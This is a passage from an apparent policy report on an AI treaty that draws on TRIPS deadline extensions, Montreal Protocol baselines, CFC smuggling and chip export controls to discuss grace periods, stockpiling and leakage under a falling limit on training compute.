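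The chosen rate of decline would probably turn out to be wrong after several years. If methods improved sixfold a year while the limit fell threefold, after five years lawful models would be 32 times as effective as the parties intended. If methods improved only 1.8-fold a year, the limit would by then be about 13 times too strict, and developers everywhere would have good reason to complain. A yearly review could correct the rate, because an error of one year's progress is small enough to fix. Governments would disagree about the evidence, though, and those with the largest AI companies would tend to find that progress had been slow.

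The last break does the most harm to the states the schedule was meant to help. By year eight the limit would be about 1.5 × 10²² operations, which 16 H100 chips could reach in 11 days. A university in Dhaka that had just bought its first small cluster could not lawfully use it for a two-week training run. The parties could leave room for that kind of work if they stopped lowering the limit at 10²⁴ operations, which it would reach in a little over four years. From then on, the models that anyone could lawfully train would again become more capable each year.

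## Deciding whether a deadline can be extended

Some governments will say they are not ready as each deadline approaches, so drafters have to decide beforehand whether the parties may move the date, and on what grounds. The longest record of such extensions comes from the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). It took effect on 1 January 1995 and gave the least developed countries (LDCs) until 2006 to apply it, a deadline since extended to 2034.

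### The original deadlines

TRIPS sets minimum standards for patents, copyright and trademarks. Patents must last at least 20 years from filing and cover every field of technology, including medicines. Many developing countries had not granted patents on medicines, so their factories could copy foreign drugs and sell them cheaply. To comply, these countries had to write new laws, train patent examiners and judges, and accept higher prices for new drugs.

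Article 65 of the *TRIPS Agreement*, as reproduced by the Japan Patent Office, gave every member one year, until 1 January 1996. Developing countries and countries moving from central planning to a market economy could take four more years, until 2000. A developing country that had not previously granted product patents in some field, such as medicines, could wait until 2005 to do so. Article 66.1 gave LDCs ten years from 1996. No member could use the longer periods to delay Articles 3 to 5, which mainly stop a member from favouring its own citizens over foreigners, or one country's citizens over another's.

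Article 65 contains no power to extend its deadlines. Under Article 66.1, however, the council of members that oversees TRIPS "shall, upon duly motivated request" from an LDC, grant an extension. The word "shall" leaves the council little room to refuse, and the article limits neither the length nor the number of extensions. The council has used it five times:

| Date of decision | Duties delayed | New deadline | Time added | What LDCs wanted |
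|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2002 | Patents and test-data protection for medicines | 1 January 2016 | 10 years | This extension, agreed by ministers in 2001 |
| 29 November 2005 | Nearly all of TRIPS | 1 July 2013 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 11 June 2013 | Nearly all of TRIPS | 1 July 2021 | 8 years | As long as a country remained an LDC |
| 6 November 2015 | Patents and test-data protection for medicines | 1 January 2033 | 17 years | No end date |
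| 29 June 2021 | Nearly all of TRIPS | 1 July 2034 | 13 years | Until a country left the LDC list, and 12 years more |

The WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) sets the current general deadline and preserves the right of least developed countries (LDCs) to request further extensions. A country loses both delays if it leaves the LDC list before they expire.

In 2005, rich members offered five years and LDCs asked for 15. The legal scholars Hold and Mercurio attribute the result to bargaining alone in *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* (2013). In 2013, the United States, the EU and several allies wanted an extension of between five and ten years, according to *Canada and access to medicines in developing countries*, and the parties settled on eight. The council made its three general decisions 33, 20 and two days before the deadlines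 they extended. If it had refused, no government could have hired and trained patent examiners in the time left.

### Duties during the delay

Rich members wanted some protection in the meantime. Article 70.8 required any country that did not yet patent medicines to accept patent applications from 1995 and store them until it was ready to examine them. Lawyers called this the mailbox. A company that filed in India in 1997 could receive a patent when examination began in 2005, and the patent would last until 2017. Without the mailbox, the invention would no longer have counted as new by 2005. Under Article 70.9, the company could also get exclusive marketing rights for up to five years while it waited. In 1997, the United States won a WTO case against India for failing to set up a proper mailbox.

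LDCs at first had the same duties on the mailbox and marketing rights. Intellectual Property Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015) reports that an earlier waiver had covered the marketing rights but not the mailbox. In 2015 WTO members waived both until 2033. As a result, a company can't file in an LDC today and claim a medicine patent when the delay ends, unless that country's own law allows it.

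Article 65.5 contains a standstill clause that bars a country from using the delay to weaken its existing protection. The original rules for LDCs had no such clause, but rich members added one in 2005. Rwanda told the council that the clause "reduces the spirit of granting an extension", according to Intellectual Property Watch. It prevented LDCs that had adopted strict patent laws early, perhaps on foreign advice, from relaxing them, but did not restrict LDCs that had adopted none. In 2013 LDCs gave up their demand for an open-ended delay, and rich members gave up the binding clause. In the replacement text, repeated in 2021, LDCs "express their determination" to preserve their progress.

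### What countries did with the time

India used its whole delay and changed its law in time for the 2005 deadline. It had stopped patenting medicines as products in the early 1970s, and its companies had learned to make foreign drugs by different processes. *TRIPS, the Doha declaration and paragraph 6 decision* describes India as the fourth-largest producer of prescription drugs by volume, supplying 22 per cent of the world's generics, which are unbranded copies. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug HIV treatment to poor countries for about $350 a year, when Western brands cost more than $10,000. The delay helped India keep an industry it had already spent a quarter of a century building.

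The poorest countries mostly used their delay to buy such drugs. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, found that governments invoked the medicines delay 46 times between 2004 and 2009. These governments included 27 of the 33 LDCs in the WTO, and 34 of the 46 uses concerned HIV drugs. The researchers found no public use after 2009. They suggest this may be because governments need not announce that they are using the delay, and because drug companies increasingly license generic makers voluntarily. The count therefore probably understates how often countries relied on the delay.

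Bangladesh is the main LDC with a large medicine industry. Local companies make nearly all the medicines sold there, helped by the freedom to copy patented drugs. But Bangladesh also had a large home market and had favoured local producers since 1982, long before TRIPS. *Rising pharmaceutical innovation in the Global South* found only a few studies of its generic makers and far less information about their research. It is hard to tell from this one case whether a delay helps a country develop new technology, and most LDCs had the same delay without building such an industry.

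Many LDCs also had patents they did not have to grant. *Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines* reports that 12 of the 17 members of one African regional patent organisation are LDCs in the WTO, as are 12 of the 18 members of another. The first, whose members are mostly French-speaking, rewrote its treaty in 1999 to match TRIPS, years before its LDC members had to comply. Some governments later announced that they would not enforce medicine patents, to reassure suppliers who feared lawsuits.

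To join the WTO in 2004, Cambodia and Nepal promised to apply TRIPS from 2007, although the deadline for existing LDC members was soon extended to 2013. A general grace period therefore offers little protection if trading partners can negotiate it away with individual countries.

### Help and preparation

TRIPS also obliges rich members to help LDCs. Article 66.2 requires them to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to LDCs, and Article 67 requires them to provide technical and financial cooperation on request, but neither article sets an amount. Hold and Mercurio cite a 2008 study in which Suerie Moon, a health-policy researcher, could not establish whether Article 66.2 had increased such incentives.

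The 2005 extension asked every LDC to submit a list of its needs, preferably by the start of 2008. By July 2013, only eight of 34 had done so. Uganda asked for $2 million and Bangladesh for about $71 million, including $14.5 million for community museums and research on traditional knowledge. Some donors thought the money should pay only for compliance with TRIPS. All eight countries received little in response. Hold and Mercurio describe a deadlock in which LDCs said they could have complied with enough help, and donors said they would have helped if LDCs had made compliance a priority.

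Hold and Mercurio also judged that LDCs expected another extension, "and probably another one after that", and that many assumed they would never have to comply. The 13-year extension granted in 2021 fits that judgement. Hold and Mercurio think intellectual property rules can benefit poor countries if introduced gradually. Many development officials doubt this, and a health minister buying cheap HIV drugs might see repeated extensions as a success.

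### Changing the date by changing the list

The TRIPS delays end when a country leaves the LDC list, so keeping a country on the list also prolongs them. The UN had already moved Bangladesh's departure from 2024 to November 2026 because of the pandemic. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly postponed it again, to 24 November 2029, along with Nepal's, according to *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). No country objected. Bangladesh's medicine makers gained three more years of the delays without the country making concessions in any WTO negotiation.

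Patents were a small part of the case for postponement. Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* reports that 73 per cent of Bangladesh's exports benefit from trade preferences for least developed countries (LDCs), and that the country meets all three criteria for leaving the list. The UN's expert committee noted that its rules do not accept a domestic political transition as a reason for delay, but said that Bangladesh's merited consideration anyway. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029* reports that the interim government had kept to the 2026 date, but that the newly elected government asked for more time within days of taking office in February.

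Nepal made a similar request in May and received the same three years, as The Hans India's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* reports. The resolution did not cover Laos, which had been due to leave on the same day.

If drafters of an AI agreement tied extra time to the LDC list, a dispute about clothing tariffs could delay Bangladesh's removal from the list, and so postpone the date by which it had to staff an incident office. They could avoid this by setting a separate final date for each duty in the agreement.

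### Extending rules on AI products and institutions

If a poor country needed still more time to meet the AI duties that can safely wait, the delay would do about as little harm to others as an LDC's late compliance with TRIPS does. Hold and Mercurio thought it very unlikely that any WTO member would bring a case against an LDC, because its market was too small and the publicity would be terrible.

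However, delaying drug patents helped patients by allowing cheap copies, while delaying rules on hospital AI would leave patients less protected. A government would therefore have less reason to seek endless extensions for AI rules than for patents. But companies selling the software would still prefer weak rules, and they may be better organised than the patients.

Several TRIPS devices could carry over:

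- **A mailbox for safety records.** A company selling a high-risk AI system would file its test results and a description of the system from the first day, and the regulator would examine them once it had staff. India's mailbox collected several thousand applications, so the regulator would need to deal with the riskiest systems first.
- **A narrow standstill.** A country could not close an incident office or stop reporting known incidents during the delay, but it could repeal an unsuccessful law on AI products. A broader clause would discourage governments from experimenting, since they could not undo a bad rule.
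- **Protection against early demands.** No party could make aid, trade or chip sales depend on another party giving up its extra time.

Help should also follow a timetable. The treaty's fund could pay for a country to assess its needs and would have to reply within six months. This would at least show which side was causing delays.

### Why the training limit should have no extension

When a country complies late with TRIPS, foreign companies mostly lose some sales. Under a limit on frontier training, an extension would keep open the haven described earlier, and each new deadline would give developers more time to use it. The leading states might accept a short delay because they could see its end, but they would have no reason to accept one that could grow to 39 years.

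Extending the deadline for registering small chip clusters would also be dangerous. In the sample schedule, poorer states have 24 months to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips. At month 24, it would take about 360 chips to reach the falling limit in a year. After a two-year extension, at month 48, about 40 chips would be enough, so a single unregistered cluster could break the limit. This deadline should therefore be final. If a customs service was still not ready, the other parties could send staff to count the chips.

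### Expiry, votes and requests

With automatic expiry, the duty begins on the set date without any decision. India's 2005 deadline worked this way. India also had a capable patent office, a large market and a WTO case behind it, so the lack of an extension clause can't take all the credit. Automatic expiry is weaker when many countries are unready at once, because the others may prefer to amend the treaty rather than declare dozens of members in breach. A government that expects this has little reason to prepare. Let c be the cost of getting ready on time, s the loss from being unready if the deadline holds, and q the chance that the parties extend it. Preparing pays only if

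c < (1 − q) × s

If getting ready costs $5 million and being caught unready would cost $20 million, a government will prepare when it thinks an extension is less than 75 per cent likely. If it thinks an extension is 90 per cent likely, it will prepare only if being caught unready would cost more than $50 million. Each extension makes the next one seem more likely, as does each neighbouring country that decides to wait.

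If the parties vote on extensions, they can consider new evidence, but the countries that benefit may control the result. The Group of 77 makes up about two-thirds of all states, so under an ordinary two-thirds rule it could keep renewing its own delay. Requiring separate majorities of developed and developing countries, as the Montreal Protocol does for tighter cuts in ozone-depleting substances, would prevent this.

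If renewal requires consensus, any party can block it or demand something in return. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. The promise lapsed in March 2026, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* explains that Brazil had wanted progress on agriculture in exchange for its support, and India had wanted an unrelated investment agreement kept out of the WTO. Renewal therefore failed over issues that had nothing to do with software. If poor countries' extra time depended on this kind of renewal, they would have to bargain for it at every conference.

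A second promise lapsed at the same meeting. Since 2001, members had agreed not to bring TRIPS complaints against measures that break no rule but deprive another member of a benefit it expected. The United States and Switzerland have long argued that members can bring such complaints once the promise ends. Most members disagree, according to the South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026), which supports the majority view. An AI agreement should specify what happens if a vote to extend a deadline fails, so that regulators in developing countries know whether their duties have begun.

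Requiring a country to give reasons for an extension can be less strict than it sounds. Under TRIPS, LDCs requested extensions as a group, and their reasons hardly changed. The 2021 decision cites the same "economic, financial and administrative constraints" as the original article, and adds the pandemic. These constraints are part of what makes a country an LDC, so a request based on them can succeed for as long as the country stays poor.

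Hold and Mercurio suggested that, instead of extending a deadline, WTO members could promise not to bring cases against LDCs for a fixed period. The duty would apply and members would acknowledge that the country was not meeting it, whereas an extension makes the same country compliant on paper. In an AI agreement, this would keep an accurate record of which countries had a working regulator. But renewing the promise would raise the same problems as extending a deadline, and some governments would refuse to be listed as in breach when donors had failed to support them.

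For product rules, drafters could allow requests only from individual countries and require each to show which posts it had filled and which laws it had drafted. The first extension could last up to two years, and each later one at most half as long as the one before. The total would stay under four years regardless of the number of extensions, and the fifth would last only about six weeks. By contrast, the general extensions under TRIPS grew from 7.5 years to 8 and then 13. For incident offices, the deadline could move by one day for each day that promised money or specialists arrived late, so the country would not need a vote on whether it deserved more time. The parties could still amend these rules, but only openly and with the consent of a majority of the states that had already met the deadline.

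## Preventing a build-up before the deadline

A fixed deadline can still fail if companies build up in the years before it. The ozone treaty gave them a reason to, because it measured developing countries' cuts from an average of their future use. A country that used more CFCs in 1995 could lawfully use more from 1999 until 2010.

### The reward for an extra tonne

Suppose a country buys one extra tonne of CFCs in 1995. Its baseline is the average of three years, so the baseline rises by a third of a tonne. The country may use all of that third each year from July 1999 to the end of 2004, half of it in 2005 and 2006, and 15 per cent of it from 2007 to 2009:

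(5.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.15) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3 tonnes

The table applies the same calculation to the later groups of chemicals, using the schedules in UNEP's published text of the current Article 5. The calculation stops at the final step of each schedule, so it leaves out the 15 or 20 per cent of HFC use that countries may keep indefinitely.

| Chemicals | Baseline years | Later allowance, in baseline-years | Earned by one extra tonne in one baseline year |
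|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1995–97 | 6.95 | 2.3 tonnes |
| HCFCs | 2009–10 | 11.4 | 5.7 tonnes |
| HFCs, most developing countries | 2020–22 | 16.4 | 5.5 tonnes |
| HFCs, ten slower countries | 2024–26 | 16.0 | 5.3 tonnes |

A longer phase-out earns a bigger reward, and so does a shorter baseline period.

The reward matters only if the country will later want more than its limit allows. An extra tonne also costs money, and somebody has to sell or store it. But the treaty's formula subtracts only exports, so it counts stored chemicals as consumption. An importer can raise a country's baseline without anyone using the chemicals.

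Countries could not inflate the 65 per cent supplement in their HFC baselines, because it is based on HCFC use in 2009 and 2010, and the parties agreed on it only in 2016.

### What happened to output

Developing countries' use of CFCs grew from the start of the grace period. Excluding China and India, it rose 39 per cent, from 18,791 tonnes in 1986 to 26,193 in 1990, Down To Earth reported. Industrialised countries cut their use by about 45 times as many tonnes over the same years. The early growth in developing countries cannot have been an attempt to raise baselines, because those were based on the 1995–97 average.

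Output grew faster than that in the largest countries. Talbot's figure for India in 1990 was 10,000 tons, and by 1995 India reported 21,780 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by the Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2005). *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) estimates that developed countries produced roughly 95 per cent of world output in 1986, which leaves about 50,000 tonnes for developing countries. By 1995 developing countries were producing 115,000 tonnes. Seidel and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the grace period.

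If producers had been racing for allowances, output should have jumped in the baseline years. The secretariat's figures, in tonnes weighted by damage to ozone, show little sign of that:

| Producer | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs | 46,672 | 44,016 | 50,324 | 47,004 |
| India, CFCs | 21,780 | 22,460 | 23,658 | 22,632 |
| Mexico, CFCs | 15,737 | 8,959 | 8,431 | 11,042 |
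| Brazil, CFCs | 11,751 | 9,434 | 9,362 | 10,182 |
| All developing countries, CFCs | 115,192 | 100,777 | 109,684 | 108,551 |
| China, halons | 37,514 | 40,269 | 45,196 | 40,993 |

India's output grew by about 4 per cent a year in the baseline period, compared with roughly 17 per cent a year in the first half of the decade. The comparison is rough because the 1990 figure comes from a different source. Chinese halon output is the exception, growing by 20 per cent in two years. China may have been inflating its baseline, or it may have been constructing many buildings that needed fire extinguishers.

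Costa Rica's consumption figures are odder. The country made no CFCs and reported consumption of 159 tonnes in 1995, 497 in 1996, 95 in 1997 and minus 204 in 1998, according to IndexMundi's *Consumption of all Ozone-Depleting Substances in ODP metric tons*, which republishes UN data. A negative figure means that a country exported more than it imported, so Costa Rica must have been exporting from a stockpile. Its net use averaged about 129 tonnes a year from 1996 to 1998, but its baseline was 250. In 2005 it reported 96 tonnes, which was within its limit of 125, but with a baseline of 129 the limit would have been 65.

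The figures don't show why the stock arrived when it did, because they would look the same whether a trader was holding CFCs for resale or an official was inflating the baseline.

China reported a similar spike in consumption, with 75,291 tonnes in 1995 and 47,089 in 1996. Including 1995 put its baseline 18 per cent above the average of the other two years. But factories in rich countries had to stop making CFCs for their own markets at the end of 1995, so buyers may simply have stocked up before supplies shrank. Brazil's CFC use, by contrast, fell in 1997, which counted towards the baseline, and peaked in 1999, which did not, according to IndexMundi.

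### The race for HFC quotas

The clearest evidence of a deliberate build-up comes from China's HFC industry. In 2019, producers added annual capacity for 80,000 tonnes of HFC-32, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) explains that some had hurried to finish plants before the 2020–22 baseline period so they could compete for larger quotas later.

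Weighted by their warming effect, those additions come to about 307 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. China set its 2024 production quota at its baseline of 1.853 billion tonnes, according to ChemRadar's *China Establishes HFCs Quota* (2023). One year's new plants could therefore have supplied about a sixth of the national allowance if they had run at full output, which new plants often don't.

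The companies were competing with each other as well as trying to get ahead of the treaty's limits. A government that must limit national output has to divide the total among its factories, usually according to past production. Each producer then wants a larger share, even if the national total is already fixed. A share is valuable because scarcity raises prices. China Chemical Reporter reports that prices of the previous generation of coolants rose sharply once quotas took effect, and CHEAA, which covers China's appliance industry, reports that HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025.

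Most of the growth in HFCs still came from ordinary demand. Chinese emissions of three common HFCs rose from 7.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022, according to IIR's *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*. This growth averaged about 22 per cent a year and began more than a decade before the parties chose the baseline years. One reason, according to Du Toit's *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (2023), is that HFCs were replacing HCFCs. China's quota for the main HCFC was shrinking at the time and fell by 2.7 per cent in 2019.

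The resulting limit was still loose. China's HFC use in 2023 was 85 per cent of its cap, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. Even after the first cut in 2029, China could use 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023. EIA blames the baseline formula. The 65 per cent supplement could have produced much of this gap even if companies had not inflated the baseline, so the gap does not measure how much they inflated it.

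An average of future years can also turn out too low. The pandemic depressed HFC use in many countries during 2020–22, and the parties addressed the effects on certain countries' baselines in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16*. In July 2025 the treaty's compliance committee still expected long discussions of requests to change baseline data, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2025). When a single period sets an allowance for decades, governments will keep asking to change it.

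### How the ozone parties limited the gain

The original Montreal Protocol had one direct safeguard, a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person on developing countries' baselines. A country already at the ceiling could not raise its baseline by consuming more. In September 1997 the parties applied the same rule to production, as the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997) records. Factory owners had little time to respond because the baseline period ended three and a half months later.

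Like the eligibility test, the rule hardly restrained China. China's baseline was less than 0.05 kilograms per person, compared with 0.25 in Brunei, so it could have raised its CFC use sixfold in the baseline years and still received the full increase in its allowance. The parties set a ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person for a second group of chemicals, but none for HCFCs or HFCs.

In 2007, the parties to the Montreal Protocol changed the baseline for developing countries' HCFC limits from their use in 2015 to the average of 2009 and 2010. This removed five years in which companies could have built up production. Seidel and colleagues describe an even larger shift of production towards developing countries for HCFCs than for CFCs, so a 2015 baseline would probably have been much more generous. Developing countries are now ahead of their required cuts, according to EIA (2025). That suggests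 their limits have not been very tight, although some countries may have switched to alternatives quickly.

The Multilateral Fund's payments for closing factories created another reason to build. The Fund agreed to pay India $82 million to close its CFC plants, which, like China's $150 million, comes to between $3,000 and $4,000 per tonne of baseline production. A company that expected such a payment could profit from building a plant in order to close it. The Fund's main defence was to refuse to pay for converting capacity installed after 25 July 1995, though the parties reopened that rule for HCFCs in 2007. The Kigali agreement has its own cut-off dates, at the start of 2020 for most developing countries and the start of 2024 for the ten on a slower schedule.

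National governments can also act before the treaty requires it. China banned new capacity for five common HFCs from 1 January 2022, two years before its freeze, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. When the ban took effect, two of the three baseline years were over and many of the new plants were running.

### Factories under construction, and half-built data centres

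Developed countries measured their cuts from 1986, which was already past when they signed, so most of them could not build up. That was hard on a country with a half-finished factory. Article 2(6), in the version that the Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023) reproduces, let a party add the output of such a factory to its 1986 figure if

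- the party was not using the developing countries' delay
- the factory was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day governments agreed on the treaty
- national law had provided for it before 1 January 1987
- the party completed it by the end of 1990
- the extra output did not raise the party's consumption above 0.5 kilograms a head

Negotiators wrote the clause for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. Its two 1987 dates make it hard to abuse, because a factory ordered in response to the treaty would not qualify. Developing countries had no use for the clause because their baseline years were still ahead, and production from any new factory would count toward their baselines automatically.

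An AI agreement would need such a clause only if it limited each state's total computing power. A uniform cap on the size of a training run has no national baseline for a half-built data centre to raise. Under a national limit, the clause would matter a great deal. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and others announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi (about 714,000 H100 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each), inside a planned campus of five gigawatts (3.6 million chips). The first 200 megawatts (143,000 chips) were due in 2026. If governments signed a treaty when only that first phase was running, the ozone treaty's wording would credit the Emirates with whatever was under contract, perhaps five times what was operating, but not with the rest of the planned campus.

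Four changes would make the clause fit AI data centres. The ozone parties allowed more than three years for completion, but a year is enough when the fastest gigawatt sites take 12 months. The exemption should cover the chips on order rather than the building, because an owner could otherwise fill an old hall with chips several times as fast as those in the original contract. The cut-off should be the day talks open, because companies could sign contracts throughout the negotiation if it were the day of signature. Chip orders and electricity agreements, which have dates and counterparties, could serve as proof in place of a national law.

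### Buying chips before export rules

Export controls are the closest parallel to a deadline in an AI agreement. They have no baseline for buyers to inflate, but they show how buyers behave when they expect a restriction.

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded the AI company DeepSeek, had already bought about 10,000 A100s, according to Chinese press reports. Nvidia designed slower versions, the A800 and H800, to stay within the rules. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter controls. They were due to receive about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, that year and the other $4 billion of chips in 2024.

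The United States announced the tighter controls on 17 October 2023 with 30 days' notice, but within a week it told Nvidia that they applied immediately. The controls covered deliveries planned for 2024.

The same thing happened with the H20, which Nvidia made for China after those rules. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to the technology news site The Information. In April Washington required a licence for that chip too. Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and being unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Orders are thus a poor measure of how many chips buyers stockpiled. Nor can all the orders be attributed to fear of new restrictions, since DeepSeek's success that January had given Chinese companies a separate reason to want more chips.

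China's share of ASML's sales of chip-making machines also rose, from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, while new Dutch licence rules were coming into force. ASML said it was filling older orders.

The 2023 episode suggests that treaties should have short notice periods, or none, for anything a company can stockpile. The US government could cancel its own notice period overnight, but treaty parties could do so only if the treaty allowed it.

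### What a stockpile is worth later

A tonne of CFCs can fill refrigerators only once, whereas chips can be used until they fail, although they fall behind newer ones. Suppose a tenth of a stockpile fails each year and each year's new chips are 40 per cent faster than the last. After five years, about 5,900 of 10,000 stockpiled chips would still work, and together they would do the work of about 1,100 new ones. The stockpile would have lost most of its value to a company competing in the market.

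A stockpile of ageing chips can still be used to break a limit that falls over time. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 10,000 chips need 116 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations. If the limit falls threefold a year, the 5,900 chips still working after five years would need only 19 hours to reach it. Even if the parties stopped lowering the limit at 10²⁴, the chips would need only two days.

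Chips bought before a ban can still be used after it takes effect. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for about two months and released it in December 2024, more than a year after Washington barred sales of that chip to China.

Trained models are a more durable stockpile than chips, because the weights never wear out. A developer with 100,000 chips could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations in the last 90 days before a limit of 10²⁶ took effect, and the resulting model would be just as capable ten years later. Only the leading companies have that many chips, so this build-up would come mostly from states that had no grace period.

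The parties could remove the incentive to train large models before the deadline by applying the training limit from the day of signature. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must already refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose, but lawyers could argue for years over whether a training run does so. It would be better to explicitly ban the deployment of any model above the limit if its training began after the talks opened. Enforcing this ban would depend on developers' records, and developers would still have the weights of the models they couldn't deploy.

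### One state under different rules

The choice of baseline matters most for a state whose chip stock is growing fast. Suppose a state has 1,000 advanced chips when the treaty is signed and doubles its stock every year, reaching 8,000 after three years, 16,000 after four and 32,000 after five. Its grace period then ends and a limit on its total stock begins.

| Rule | Limit | Chips it must switch off | Limit if it buys everything a year early |
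|---|---|---|---|
| Past baseline (chips at signature) | 1,000 | 31,000 | 1,000 |
| Future average (years 3 to 5) | 18,667 | 13,333 | 37,333 |
| Absolute cap of 10,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 |
| Lower of the average and the cap | 10,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 |

A baseline set in the past can't be inflated, but no growing state would accept it, because it would have to switch off 31 of every 32 chips. If the baseline is instead an average over a future period, a state can double it by buying its chips a year early, or raise it by leasing chips for three years and then returning them. But a state that doubles its chips every year ends the period with far more than its average, so it would still have to cut on the first day of the limit.

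With an absolute cap, a state knows from the beginning how far it can grow and gains nothing by hurrying to build up. India would still call the cap a penalty for being large. Using the lower of the average and the cap, as the ozone treaty did, would create a problem for small states. With a cap of 10,000 chips, a state averaging 3,000 would be held to 3,000 and would have a reason to inflate its figures. A cap alone avoids this. If the parties want a link to past use, they could multiply the number of chips at signature by a growth factor they fix in advance, much as the HFC formula adds a share of old HCFC use.

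The sample schedule for registering chips uses absolute thresholds, so it has no baseline to inflate, but it still allows a build-up. The trigger is orders totalling more than 1,000 chips within a year, so a state could order 900 a year for two years and hold 1,800 in small unregistered clusters by month 24. That is five times as many as it would need to exceed the training limit then in force by running them for a year. The trigger should instead count every chip shipped since the treaty took effect, and the threshold should fall as the training limit does.

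## Keeping delayed countries from supplying everyone else

A country that builds up factories or chips during its grace period may want to sell to places where the limits already apply. A company bound by a limit can also move the forbidden activity to a country with extra time. Both are forms of leakage, the movement of a restricted good or activity between states that are bound and states that are not yet bound. Under the ozone treaty, most leakage was in goods. By the mid-1990s, smugglers were bringing thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States and Europe.

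### Why two timetables create a black market

The European Union ended most CFC production in 1995, and the United States did so in 1996. Millions of cars and refrigerators there still ran on CFC-12 and had to be modified to use newer coolants. Their owners would buy CFC-12 as long as it cost less than converting or scrapping the machine. Chinese factories, which had until 2010 to stop production, kept selling it cheaply. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), traders could buy CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram and sell it in the EU for $35.

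Smuggling pays when

P − D − c > q × F

To deter smuggling, the chance of being caught multiplied by the trader's loss if caught has to exceed the trader's gain. If a gas sells for $35 a kilogram where the limit applies and $2 where it does not yet apply, and moving it costs $3, the gain is $30 a kilogram. If the authorities catch one shipment in ten, the loss has to exceed $300 a kilogram, more than eight times the higher price.

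Governments can catch more smugglers and punish them harder. They can also narrow the price gap that makes smuggling profitable, by helping owners convert their equipment or by reducing the cheap supply. The United States widened the gap by taxing CFCs, because smugglers didn't pay the tax.

### How much, and from where

Clark and Newman, two investigators at the same agency, put illegal trade in the mid-1990s at around 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide, over 12 per cent of global production. Their 2001 report, *Unfinished Business*, also mentions an estimate that a fifth of all ozone-depleting chemicals traded came from illegal sources. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* gives a figure of up to 38,000 tons a year, about a fifth of legal trade. US authorities thought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-12 entered the country in 1994–95.

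Industry analysts estimated Europe's black market in CFCs at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, while the agency claimed 6,000 to 10,000 tons in September 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says*. Companies selling legal substitutes and campaigners both had a reason to make the black market look large, so the lower figure is safer, though even that would have been a serious breach.

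The first big supplier was Russia, which had no grace period because the Montreal Protocol treated it as a developed country. It should have stopped producing CFCs in 1996, but its factories kept running until the end of 2000, when donor governments paid to close them. The treaty let countries trade recycled CFCs without limit, so brokers in Europe bought new Russian CFCs, declared them as recycled, and sent much of the gas on to the United States. In 1995 the European Commission licensed one British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, although Russia had no incentive to recover used gas while it could make new gas. The Independent reported around the same time that Britain had imported 3,800 tonnes from Russia in six months, before the government had issued rules on penalties.

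China replaced Russia as the main source of illegal CFCs in the later 1990s, and its grace period did matter. Chinese CFC output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to about 44,000 in 1996, lawfully and in theory for domestic use. Investigators posing as buyers in 1997 and 1998 easily found Chinese traders willing to ship to Europe. Down To Earth's *The main source of the illegal trade in ozone-gobbling chemicals* also lists India as an alleged source. No estimate divides the total between Russia and developing countries, so it is unclear how much smaller the black market would have been if every country had stopped production on the same day. Russia's part in it suggests that it would have existed anyway.

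### Legal exports for "basic domestic needs"

A third source was the CFCs that producers in rich countries could still legally make for developing countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) explains that this production was allowed so that developing countries would not spend scarce money on new CFC plants they would soon have to shut.

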